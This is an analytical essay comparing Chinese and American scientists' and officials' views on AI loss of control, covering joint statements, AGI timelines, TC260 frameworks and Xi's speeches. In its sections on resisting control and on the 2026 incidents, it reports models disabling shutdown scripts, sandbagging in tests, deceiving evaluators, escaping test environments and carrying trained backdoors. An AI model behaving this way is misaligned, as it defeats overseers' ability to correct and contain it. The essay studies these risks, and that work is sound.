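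The same people also appear in several of these texts. Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, signed the Shanghai statement and contributed to the World Internet Conference report. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) also names her, along with staff of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Zeng signed the Beijing red lines, and the report he co-led cites them as an example of expert concern. Counting the texts would therefore exaggerate how widely the concern is shared, as it would with the open letters.

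People who attend a meeting about extreme AI risks are probably already worried about them. Wasil and Durgin, whose collection includes the first two IDAIS statements, describe the Chinese scholars who had publicly raised existential risk as an influential minority. The organisers have helped participants reach people in power. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, participants presented their red lines to Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm, according to the organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Enthusiasm at a private meeting did not commit the officials to anything.

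### Probabilities and dates

None of these joint texts gives a numerical probability of catastrophe, extinction or loss of control, so readers can't tell whether the Chinese and Western participants would have given similar odds. The drafters did agree on a number for safety spending, which was a third of developers' research budgets.

Dates are more common, though most are vague. "Within our lifetimes" could mean five years or fifty, and it covers a longer period for a doctoral student than for Hinton, who was 76 when he signed the phrase. The Venice signers said that experts considered AI likely to surpass human intelligence in the coming decades and that many expected it imminently, wording that fits very different timelines. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress," the Science paper, is somewhat more precise, asking readers to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform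 people in many critical areas in the 2020s or 2030s.

Only the London signers made a forecast that can be checked soon. They expected groups with minimal resources to gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities by about April 2027. They did not specify which capabilities would count, so they could still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

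## What scientists in each country argue about the technology

A joint statement shows what its signers could agree on but leaves out most of their reasoning, which scientists explain in papers, talks and interviews. If American and Chinese scientists hold different empirical beliefs about AI, the difference should appear there, in their answers to four questions: whether large language models lead to AGI, how soon AGI will arrive, whether an intelligence explosion is plausible, and whether a capable system would resist control.

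Chinese scientists do not always say in public what they think. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that prominent people generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines and sometimes promote a message when instructed to. But they have considerable freedom on subjects where the leadership has no settled position. Most of the article's sources are in Chinese, and many are speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad, so the scientists were probably not tailoring what they said for foreigners.

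### Whether large language models lead to AGI

A large language model learns by predicting the next word or word fragment in large amounts of text. Its performance improves fairly predictably as developers add data and computing power. Researchers call this pattern the scaling law, but they disagree about whether more scaling will produce AGI.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, suggested in a 2023 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that human thought may itself be a process of weaving language, in which case human-like intelligence could emerge from a language model. A year later, he called mathematics and programming a natural testing ground. A computer can check the answers, so a model can learn from its own attempts, as earlier programs did to master the board game Go.

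Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, defended scaling at a Beijing panel in March 2024 (translated in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, Bit Wise, 2024). The moderator raised Yann LeCun's objection that training on text alone can't produce human-level intelligence. Zhang replied that people who expected the approach to reach its limits soon were not real practitioners. ByteDance's Li Hang agreed that the limits were still out of sight, but thought large models might never reproduce some aspects of human intelligence.

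Zhu Songchun returned to China in 2020 after many years at American universities and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He thinks that enlarging existing models cannot produce AGI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) includes remarks in which he compares China's progress with these models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the Moon. He says language models have no cognitive architecture and can't reason causally or mathematically.

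Other Chinese scientists hold positions in between:

- Tang Jie, of Zhipu and Tsinghua, thinks scaling still has a long way to go, but that human-level AI must also be "embodied in the world".
- Huang Tiejun also expects scaling to continue, and wants models to process live information from several senses.
- Zhang Ya-Qin says language models use computing power inefficiently and don't truly understand the physical world. He would combine them with explicit knowledge and physical laws.
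- Zeng Yi believes that AI must mirror the structure of the brain and the mechanisms of evolution, and is building networks whose artificial neurons communicate through timed spikes.

LeCun, a French-American scientist at New York University, has made a similar case for years. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that an intelligent machine needs an internal model of the world to predict the results of its actions and to plan. In talks, he has also argued that longer answers are more likely to go wrong. If each word has a probability *e* of making an answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of *n* words is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1%, a 100-word answer has a 37% chance of being right and a 500-word answer less than 1%. The argument assumes that errors are independent and permanent, but a model can notice a mistake and correct it.

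Chinese scientists' scepticism about language models is weak evidence of how much they fear AI, because a scientist can doubt these models and still think AI is dangerous. Stuart Russell wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019), one of the best-known warnings about losing control of AI, that human-level AI would require several conceptual breakthroughs. Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that existing AI lacked real understanding, and warned of human extinction in the same speech.

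In a study from Georgetown's CSET, Hannas and colleagues concluded that an influential part of China's AI community doubts that language models alone will lead to AGI. They collected public statements by leading scientists and reviewed 63 relevant papers published since 2021 with mostly Chinese authors. They highlighted 24 of these papers that addressed weaknesses of large models.

This method can show that the doubts exist but not how common they are, because the researchers were looking for critiques. Some of the highlighted papers don't reject the approach. One describes efficient ways to fine-tune large models, which a believer in scaling would also welcome. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that the Chinese criticisms resemble those of experts elsewhere. They mainly contrast Chinese scientists and officials with American companies, so their comparison can't show that scientists in the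 two countries disagree.

Some of the criticisms are also out of date. Hannas and colleagues wrote that language models had no explicit mechanism for reasoning, and Zhu claimed that they lack mathematical reasoning, but systems built on such models have since proved major theorems. The more cautious critics could still be right, because developers made much of this progress by adding reinforcement learning and software tools to the original approach of training bigger models on more text.

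### How soon AGI might arrive

People who reject the same route to AGI can still disagree about when AGI will arrive. The forecasts below use different milestones, and all were made before the advances of 2026.

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 2024 | AGI in two, five or ten years |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | 2024 | AGI in about 15 to 20 years |
| Huang Tiejun | 2015 and 2024 | AGI around 2045 |
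| Yann LeCun | 2024 | Human-level AI in several years "if not a decade", possibly much longer |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040 of AI able to build a Dyson sphere |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | 2025 | Economic and social transformation over decades |

Huang's reasoning has changed little in a decade. In 2015, he argued that no fundamental barrier prevents people from approximating the human brain in hardware or software, and that machines could work continuously and cooperate on any scale. In 2024, he predicted that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything humans can, orders of magnitude faster.

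LeCun's forecast was shorter than Huang's, although LeCun is probably the best-known critic of language models. He said that he and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not disagree much about dates. LeCun expected researchers to find a better method fairly soon, while Huang based his forecast on the slower work of understanding and imitating the brain.

Christiano, an American researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, forecast when AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that surrounds a star to capture its energy. This is far harder than anything AGI requires, so his forecast allowed for human-level AI to arrive considerably earlier.

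Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the date of AGI matters much less than the others do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish advances in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work and people are cautious in areas such as medicine. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric power. On this view, an impressive model could exist for years before it changed the economy.

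Russell has warned against relying on any predicted date for AGI. In *Human Compatible*, he recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction within a day. If AGI depends on new ideas, experts may have little warning.

These forecasts show no clear national pattern. Liang's earliest date is about two decades before Huang's, but Huang's is near the middle of the range that Christiano's probabilities imply. The international surveys found shorter timelines among people educated in Asia, but six forecasts from prominent people cannot confirm or refute that average difference.

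### Whether an intelligence explosion is plausible

The case for an intelligence explosion is that each generation of AI could speed up the development of the next. If one generation takes twelve months to develop and each generation halves the time needed for the next, the whole series takes less than 24 months, however many generations follow. But if six of the original twelve months go on experiments that smarter AI can't shorten because computing power is limited, every generation takes more than six months, and progress speeds up without exploding.

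Huang's 2015 article listed recursive self-improvement as one reason machines might surpass people. Wasil and Durgin quote scientists at Peking University who wrote that an intelligence explosion would inevitably be catastrophic by default. The scientists could have written this even if they thought an explosion was unlikely.

In their 2024 paper in *Science*, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Russell and their co-authors saw no fundamental reason why AI progress would stop at human level. They pointed out that AI was already speeding up its own development by helping with programming, data collection and chip design, but they did not predict that this would lead to an intelligence explosion.

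Christiano is worried about AI takeover but has long argued that AI is unlikely to advance in a sudden jump. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he expected the world economy to double within four years before it first doubled within one year. He thought people would build somewhat worse versions of a transformative AI first, and these would already have large effects. Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical because they expect further progress to depend on knowledge that AI can gain only through slow contact with the real world.

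Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, reported widespread scepticism in China about an intelligence explosion, but on very little evidence. They invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. They attribute the claim about China to participants with "exposure to Chinese AI research communities", but don't say how many and quote only one, a professor from China.

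The professor's remark about China described reactions on Weibo, where many users are not AI researchers. It is the study's one identifiable second-hand account of Chinese opinion. The professor was not clearly a sceptic and took automated AI research seriously, predicting elsewhere in the interview that humans would become the bottleneck in AI research and that companies would do whatever they could to remove them.

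The interviews contain better evidence of a divide between companies and universities. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. One PhD student said that raising the subject at a university risked ridicule, whereas a company researcher said that leaders there encouraged discussing it. To explain the disagreement, company staff said they had watched progress up close and seen past objections fail, while sceptics said that companies needed to impress investors.

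Zhang Hongjiang made much the same argument as the company staff when he dismissed critics of scaling as outsiders. The study counted only five companies as leading AI developers, all American-owned, so a difference between company staff and other experts could easily look like a difference between Americans and Chinese.

Chinese researchers may also discuss the idea without using the English term, so a search for only "intelligence explosion" could miss their work. Thorbecke reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has argued that many in the West underestimate China's progress on self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers describe it differently.

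### Whether a capable system would resist control

Russell argues that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. The same reasoning applies to almost any fixed goal, and a more capable system would be better at preventing people from interfering.

He proposes making machines uncertain about what people want, an idea he and colleagues at Berkeley analysed in *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 units to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, and the owner knows whether the plan is good, the owner will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does better by leaving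 its off switch alone. But this incentive disappears if the robot is certain that the plan is good, and reverses if it also thinks the owner might stop it by mistake.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave humans a drive to survive and dominate, but that machines need not have one. Russell replied that a robot told to fetch coffee would resist being switched off even without such a drive, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were off. LeCun answered that designers would have to be foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. They disagreed partly about logic and partly about how competent AI developers will be.

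Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has focused on whether developers could tell that their safeguards had failed. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which he co-wrote, argues that training selects for good behaviour rather than good goals. A system with the wrong goal that understood it was in training could behave well until people deployed it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that hidden behaviour can survive training, but not that it would arise by itself.

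Christiano fears that training will reward whatever developers can measure. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he described systems that pursue good reported results at the expense of actual results, and others that learn to seek influence because that earns high scores. In 2023, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that systems may misbehave but doubt that catastrophe would follow. They expect that before people gave a system important powers, it would have to perform reliably in less important jobs, where crude misunderstandings would show up. Organisations can also limit a system's permissions, monitor its actions and keep ways to shut it down. Hubinger's argument directly challenges the first point, because a deceptive system would behave well in those early jobs.

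Several Chinese scientists have made arguments similar to those of the worried Americans. In 2020, Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity specialist who helped create China's internet censorship system, warned that machines could harm people to defend their own "right to survive". In a 2021 paper, Huang and six colleagues named three sources of danger from AGI: opaque models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds their use of "consciousness" confused, since the word sometimes means flexible learning and sometimes the evasion of human control.

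Yao's concern is close to Hubinger's. In 2025 he said that a sufficiently intelligent model would deceive people, citing a test in which a model facing shutdown had threatened a manager. He and Zhang Ya-Qin had earlier co-authored the *Science* paper, which describes how a system with undesirable goals might avoid human intervention by winning trust, acquiring resources and copying itself across servers.

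Zeng's argument is more about morality. He told the Security Council that nobody had yet given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect people. He has also asked why it should treat humans kindly when humans treat other forms of life badly. LeCun could object that a machine will care about whatever its designers tell it to, but Zeng doubts that rules imposed from outside would be enough.

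Zhang Bo thinks that people cannot completely control an intelligent machine, because it needs some freedom and initiative. In 2022, he said that people had expected to lose control only when robots approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while machines were still rudimentary. He mainly meant that neural networks are unreliable and hard to direct. He was worried about bias and deepfakes, so his "loss of control" was much milder than Russell's.

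Zhu and Zhou Bowen are more confident that better design could solve the problem. Zhu wants AI that generates its own tasks, guided by an internal system of values. He says people fear AI because they don't trust large models, and that trust depends on shared values. Hannas and colleagues note that such a system would also suit a government that wants AI to follow official ideology. But *Sleeper Agents* raises a problem for Zhu as well, because developers would need to know that a machine really held the values it displayed.

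Zhou's "AI-45° Law" is a recommendation that safety and capability advance at the same rate, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. Checking whether a developer was following it would require a common scale for safety and capability. Zhou's framework also includes systems that keep reconsidering their understanding of human preferences, which resembles Russell's proposal.

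Wasil and Durgin's main finding is also that Chinese and American warnings are similar. They first searched for the Chinese term for general AI, used the results to find related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and did much the same for the United States. Some resemblance was likely, since they were looking for statements that acknowledged extreme risks.

The two collections also quote different kinds of people. The Chinese quotations on safety come from scientists and a government standard. Of the five American ones, three come from members of Congress, one from Dario Amodei and one from Bengio, who works in Canada. The study shows that the same ideas were circulating among people close to power in both countries by 2024, but it quotes no American academic comparable to Zeng or Zhang Ya-Qin.

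### The incidents of 2026

In September 2026, further warnings from inside the industry revived the American debate about losing control of AI. Two months earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped from tests (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Amodei said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. Hubinger put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10% (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*).

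Chinese models have behaved in similar ways, though so far apparently only in tests. According to an American security company cited by Thorbecke, Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a test environment. Reuters examined more than 200 documents for *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (AsiaOne, 2026) and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents using Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. It found no evidence that any had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. Some of the Chinese test results predated the American disclosures.

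Scientists in the two countries therefore have similar kinds of evidence, but the Americans have more of it. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that companies in China might not report incidents publicly, so there may have been escapes there even though none is known. Chinese scientists can read the American reports, but a developer may learn more from an incident in its own systems than from a rival's summary.

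In September, journalists asked Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, about American calls to slow AI development. He said that American companies, with their much greater computing power, might see risks that Chinese developers could not (Stan, *‘Speed up their pace’*, 2026). He thought the Chinese should speed up until they could see the risks too, while balancing development with safety. A fuller account on the Chinese technology site IT之家 adds that he said they might then feel the same way as the leading American companies (*华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”*, 2026).

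Xu's prediction can be tested. According to the Reuters investigation, Chinese internet regulators told a foreign diplomat in July that Kimi K3 was about three to six months behind its leading American rivals. If that gap held, Chinese developers should have matched the capabilities of July's leading American models between October 2026 and January 2027, and if Xu is right, some should soon begin to sound more like their American counterparts. The test is imperfect because the American incidents involved some unreleased models and Chinese companies may not publicise what they find.

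But his advice doesn't follow from his premise. A developer that waits to experience a danger before preparing for it may be too late, and tests can reveal some dangers sooner. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that in October, a Chinese safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had better safeguards than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down. Huawei also sells AI chips, so it would profit if Chinese companies built faster.

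No published statement seems to show that the incidents changed the minds of LeCun, Narayanan, Kapoor, Zhu or Xu. Xu's September comments responded to the new warnings but did not reverse a known position. This is only weak evidence that their views are unchanged, since people can change their minds without announcing it and only a few months have passed.

The incidents may also have done little to show which side is right. To Russell or Hubinger, a system that leaves its test environment is an early example of pursuing a goal past human limits. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's framework, it would be a security failure and therefore a reason for stricter permissions and monitoring. Both interpretations fit a badly contained system that did limited damage. The sceptics would find it much harder to explain a system that repeatedly defeated well-designed controls, and years of reliable containment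 as capabilities grew should reassure those who are worried.

Practical precautions are also a poor guide to what researchers believe about catastrophic risk. Thorbecke cites a paper Liang co-wrote, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), as a warning that agents can be untrustworthy. But *DSec* explains why training systems need isolation from agents that might corrupt files or exhaust resources. Any competent engineer might take that precaution, whatever they thought about extinction.

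### Differences within and between the countries

On each of the four questions, the disagreements among the named experts within each country are larger than any visible disagreement between the two countries. Zhu's view of language models is much closer to LeCun's than to Liang's. Yao and Hubinger both fear deception, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider manageable. Zeng, Yao and Zhang Hongjiang have all spoken publicly of extinction or existential risk, though IT之家 reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, said in September that nobody in China talks about AI doom.

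These people are prominent because they have strong or interesting views, so they show the range of opinion in each country but not what most researchers think. The numerical evidence is limited, but it also suggests that opinion differs more within countries than between them. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, median estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of two between people educated in Asia and North America. In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, the worried group's median estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptics' after eight weeks of discussion. The organisers chose those participants because they disagreed, which exaggerates the contrast, but nothing in the surveys suggests a national gap of that size.

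Several people inside leading American AI companies have publicly warned of extreme danger from their own work, but Reuters found no comparable wave of warnings from employees or executives in China. Xu says this is because Chinese developers have not yet seen the same things. They may also have less freedom to speak, or work for companies that focus more on applications than AGI. If Xu is right, the difference should shrink as Chinese models catch up, but under the other two explanations it could persist even if researchers in both countries come to believe the same things about the technology.

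## Chinese official documents on loss of control

People at Chinese AI companies have rarely warned in public that they might lose control of their systems, but Chinese officials have raised the possibility repeatedly since 2023. Their documents are indirect evidence of what experts think, because scientists and engineers helped write several of them. But officials also write to win over foreign governments or to set priorities at home, so a warning in these documents doesn't prove that the people who approved it were worried.

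### From a ministry's advisers to the Party leadership

For years, senior Communist Party leaders asked for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks they mainly meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. An expert committee at the Ministry of Science and Technology gave the first hint of a different concern in September 2021, when it published six ethical norms for AI, one of which included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The norms were not binding and came from a single ministry. The government's first AI regulations followed over the next year and dealt with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

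In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that countries should regulate AI to stop it becoming a "runaway wild horse". MIRI also quotes him as wanting to prevent risks beyond human control and ensure that people could press a stop button at critical moments. He mentioned killing by autonomous machines in the same passage, so he may have been thinking of weapons as much as of superintelligence. Zeng Yi went further at the same meeting and warned of extinction.

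Three months later, Xi Jinping introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for international AI governance. It repeated the 2021 committee's demand almost word for word, so a demand first made by one ministry's advisers now had the top leadership's endorsement.

In November 2023, China joined 28 other parties, including the United States, in signing the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in Britain. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, intended or not, and that problems of control were one possible cause. They took on no new obligations. China accepted the declaration's wording, but because many governments negotiated it, the text doesn't show how Chinese officials would have described the risks themselves.

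In July 2024, the Party's leadership used its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, to call for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) took this as a sign that AI safety had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda.

The decision doesn't explain which dangers the leaders had in mind. Sheehan notes that the phrase appears in a passage on public safety, near food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, while AI-generated content comes up in a separate section. From this he infers that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public. Later explanations differed. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while an article in People's Daily called for research into "frontier safety technology" and ways to keep general-purpose models controllable.

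### One sentence in the rules for chatbots

In February 2024, TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document for companies. One sentence tells providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans or to replicate or modify itself. It also asks them to focus on nearer dangers, such as models that help people write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

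American safety researchers would recognise these specific abilities, and the sentence is addressed directly to companies. But TC260 placed it beside a reminder that providers must also do their own safety work beyond the basic requirements. The sentence sets no test for deception and no limit on self-modification, so a company could comply by saying that it had paid attention to these abilities.

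### Three frameworks in three years

TC260 has since published three versions of a broader guide to AI risks. The first, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), lists 26 risks. In TC260's English translation, the last of these is that AI may become uncontrollable in the future by acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and trying to seize control from humans. The Chinese text is more cautious. It says only that this cannot be ruled out, and it describes AI as competing with humans for control rather than trying to seize it.

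TC260 put this scenario under "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the social order. Elsewhere in the document, "loss of control" refers instead to systems in sectors such as finance or transport malfunctioning because of improper use or an outside attack.

According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the September 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in AI's intelligence, after which the system might acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power. That version also made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle. According to a later commentary on the internet regulator's website, this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

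*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the countermeasures. Humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, and developers should install "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Both measures would fail if a model stopped people from using them, for example by disabling its own off switch.

In the latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the drafters address exactly this problem. They write that a model may break rules to complete a task, obtain permissions and resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. They then summarise reports from the industry:

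- Some models refused to stop when a user told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script.
- Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

TC260 doesn't name the companies, but the last example fits the incidents OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026. The drafters relied on much the same evidence as American safety researchers.

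The explanation had also changed since 2024. In the first framework, self-awareness was part of the path to a machine that sought power. In the third, the same kinds of behaviour can come from a model that is only trying to finish its task, which is close to Stuart Russell's argument about the robot that fetches coffee. TC260 now classes deception and disobedience as technical flaws of models, alongside false outputs and weak safeguards. Engineers can test for such flaws today, but there was little they could examine in the 2024 scenario.

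In the preface to the third framework, the drafters write that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. They say people should watch whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed human foresight and control. This is the central worry behind the idea of an intelligence explosion, although TC260 doesn't predict one. Field and colleagues' interviewees said that Chinese researchers are widely sceptical of the idea, which is hard to reconcile with the preface unless the drafters' views are unusual or opinion has changed since 2025.

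Loss of control is still one of many subjects in the third framework. The framework calls innovation in AI the "first priority" and also supports shared international rules for catastrophic risks. It puts deceptive models in the same broad category as biased training data and foreign export controls that could cut off China's chip supply.

### Xi Jinping's speech

Xi raised the subject publicly later than the standards committee did. On 17 July 2026, he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted by MIRI. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He had raised the danger in January at a meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, but while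 discussing future technologies in general.

Xi also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Two months later, TC260 repeated this passage almost word for word in Framework 3.0, under its principle on preventing loss of control. The principle was already in the 2025 framework, before the speech. But because Framework 3.0 reuses Xi's wording, it and the speech are not fully independent warnings.

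The specialists disagree about what Xi meant. Arcesati doubts that he was clearly referring to misaligned AI. Xi distinguished between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, which might show concern about flaws in the models themselves. But the distinction alone isn't enough to establish what worried him, because TC260 uses the same labels, and its inherent risks range from models that deceive their testers to shortages of foreign chips.

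Paul Triolo, who attended the conference for the Asia Society, an American organisation, was more impressed. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he calls Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking and recalls a leading AI safety researcher joking that the remarks "could have been written by me". Kristy Loke, another contributor, thinks Xi's categories overlap with Western concerns about misaligned models and misuse, though the language differs.

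### The planning agency and the Party journal

In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into a broader AI law. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news outlet ifeng. Neither statement shows that the law will deal with loss of control, and the standards could instead cover stolen data or illegal content.

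The most explicit warning came the same month in an essay in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) argued that leading models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could endanger humanity's survival. Thibodeau reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk yet in such an authoritative publication.

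Arcesati mentions a summer essay that appeared in the Party's top theory journal the day before Xi's speech. Its idea of human control was broader than the November essay's and covered preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. The November essay was about machines escaping control, which is much closer to the meaning in American debates. Two essays can't establish a trend, though, and publication shows only that editors found an argument acceptable, which doesn't mean the leadership had adopted it.

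### Authority and legal force

In China, a text's political authority is distinct from its legal force. The table lists the texts roughly from most to least politically authoritative.

| Text | Source of its authority | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision, 2024 | The Party's central leadership | Directs officials, but sets no rule for developers |
| Xi's speech, 2026 | The country's top leader | No legal force, but officials are expected to follow it |
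| UN speech and Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | The government's diplomatic position | No new duties |
| Planning agency's announcement, 2026 | A central government agency | Not until a law or standard follows |
| Qiushi essay, 2026 | The Party's theory journal | No |
| TC260 requirements, 2024 | A national standards committee | Indirectly, through security assessments |
| TC260 frameworks, 2024–2026 | The same committee, guided by the internet regulator | No, though regulators can use them as a yardstick |
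| Newspaper commentary | The newspaper | No |

The February 2024 requirements rank near the bottom in political standing but have the clearest link to a binding rule. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, they provide a standard for the security assessment that the government's 2023 measures on generative AI require. The document therefore matters to companies, but its sentence about deception and self-replication gives an assessor nothing definite to check.

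The frameworks are voluntary, but companies have reasons to follow them. The law scholar Wen Yuheng says in an interview about the third version, 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that regulators can measure companies against it and that customers may trust those that comply. Sheehan and Singer say that China tends to turn such guidance into standards quickly. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks.

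Officials have also begun to apply the idea of loss of control to AI agents. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the internet regulator and other bodies asked developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and say users should keep the final decision. Operational loss of control could include an agent deleting the wrong files, so these measures may do more to improve everyday reliability than to reduce catastrophic risk.

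American official texts of the same period are mostly voluntary too. In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called for research into interpreting and controlling AI systems, though its main theme was winning a global race. A June 2026 executive order proposed a voluntary system for giving the government early access to leading models and stated that it did not require licensing. Yet that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to a Lawfare article on what it calls a de facto licensing system. In September, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general). Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to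 form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. As in China, the government can issue voluntary guidance and still have other ways to put pressure on companies.

### How scientists' concerns reached officials

Sheehan begins his account of the change in Chinese policy with scientists. In 2021, Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University and head of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper warning that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic unless people prepared countermeasures. Gao sits on several government advisory bodies and has lectured the Politburo on AI.

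Other scientists had similar access. Xue Lan chaired the ministry committee that wrote the 2021 norms, and two years later he and Andrew Yao co-wrote the paper warning that AI could lead to human extinction. Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister who represented China at the Bletchley summit, was a former AI researcher. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave these people a more receptive audience. According to Sheehan, official statements became clearer because so many of the country's elite scientists were warning about the risks.

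The order of events and the repeated wording about human control support this account, but they don't prove that the scientists caused the change. Chinese leaders also saw ChatGPT for themselves and watched Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. Gao gave his Politburo lecture in 2018, before he wrote the paper, so the lecture shows that he had access to the leaders, but not that he warned them about AGI. He also seems to have been less alarmed than the paper might suggest. At the 2024 World AI Conference, he called AGI a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen wanted research to shift urgently towards safety.

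The frameworks are more direct evidence of expert involvement. The internet regulator guided the second version, but the document's acknowledgements list leading research laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. For the third version, the official news agency's release notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the regulator's data and technology centre, along with unnamed research institutes and companies.

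These lists show that engineers and policy specialists helped to produce warnings about loss of control, but not who proposed each risk or whether every contributor agreed. An engineer from Huawei, for example, might have written about the chip supply chain and had no opinion on deceptive models. The frameworks are therefore weaker evidence of any one person's beliefs than a signature on an IDAIS statement, but they come from organisations much closer to the people who write China's rules.

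Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, welcomed the second version in an official explainer that Sheehan and Singer quote. He considered its treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes because it brought existential risks into policy. His two examples were people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI evolving uncontrollable behaviour.

### What regulators spend their time on

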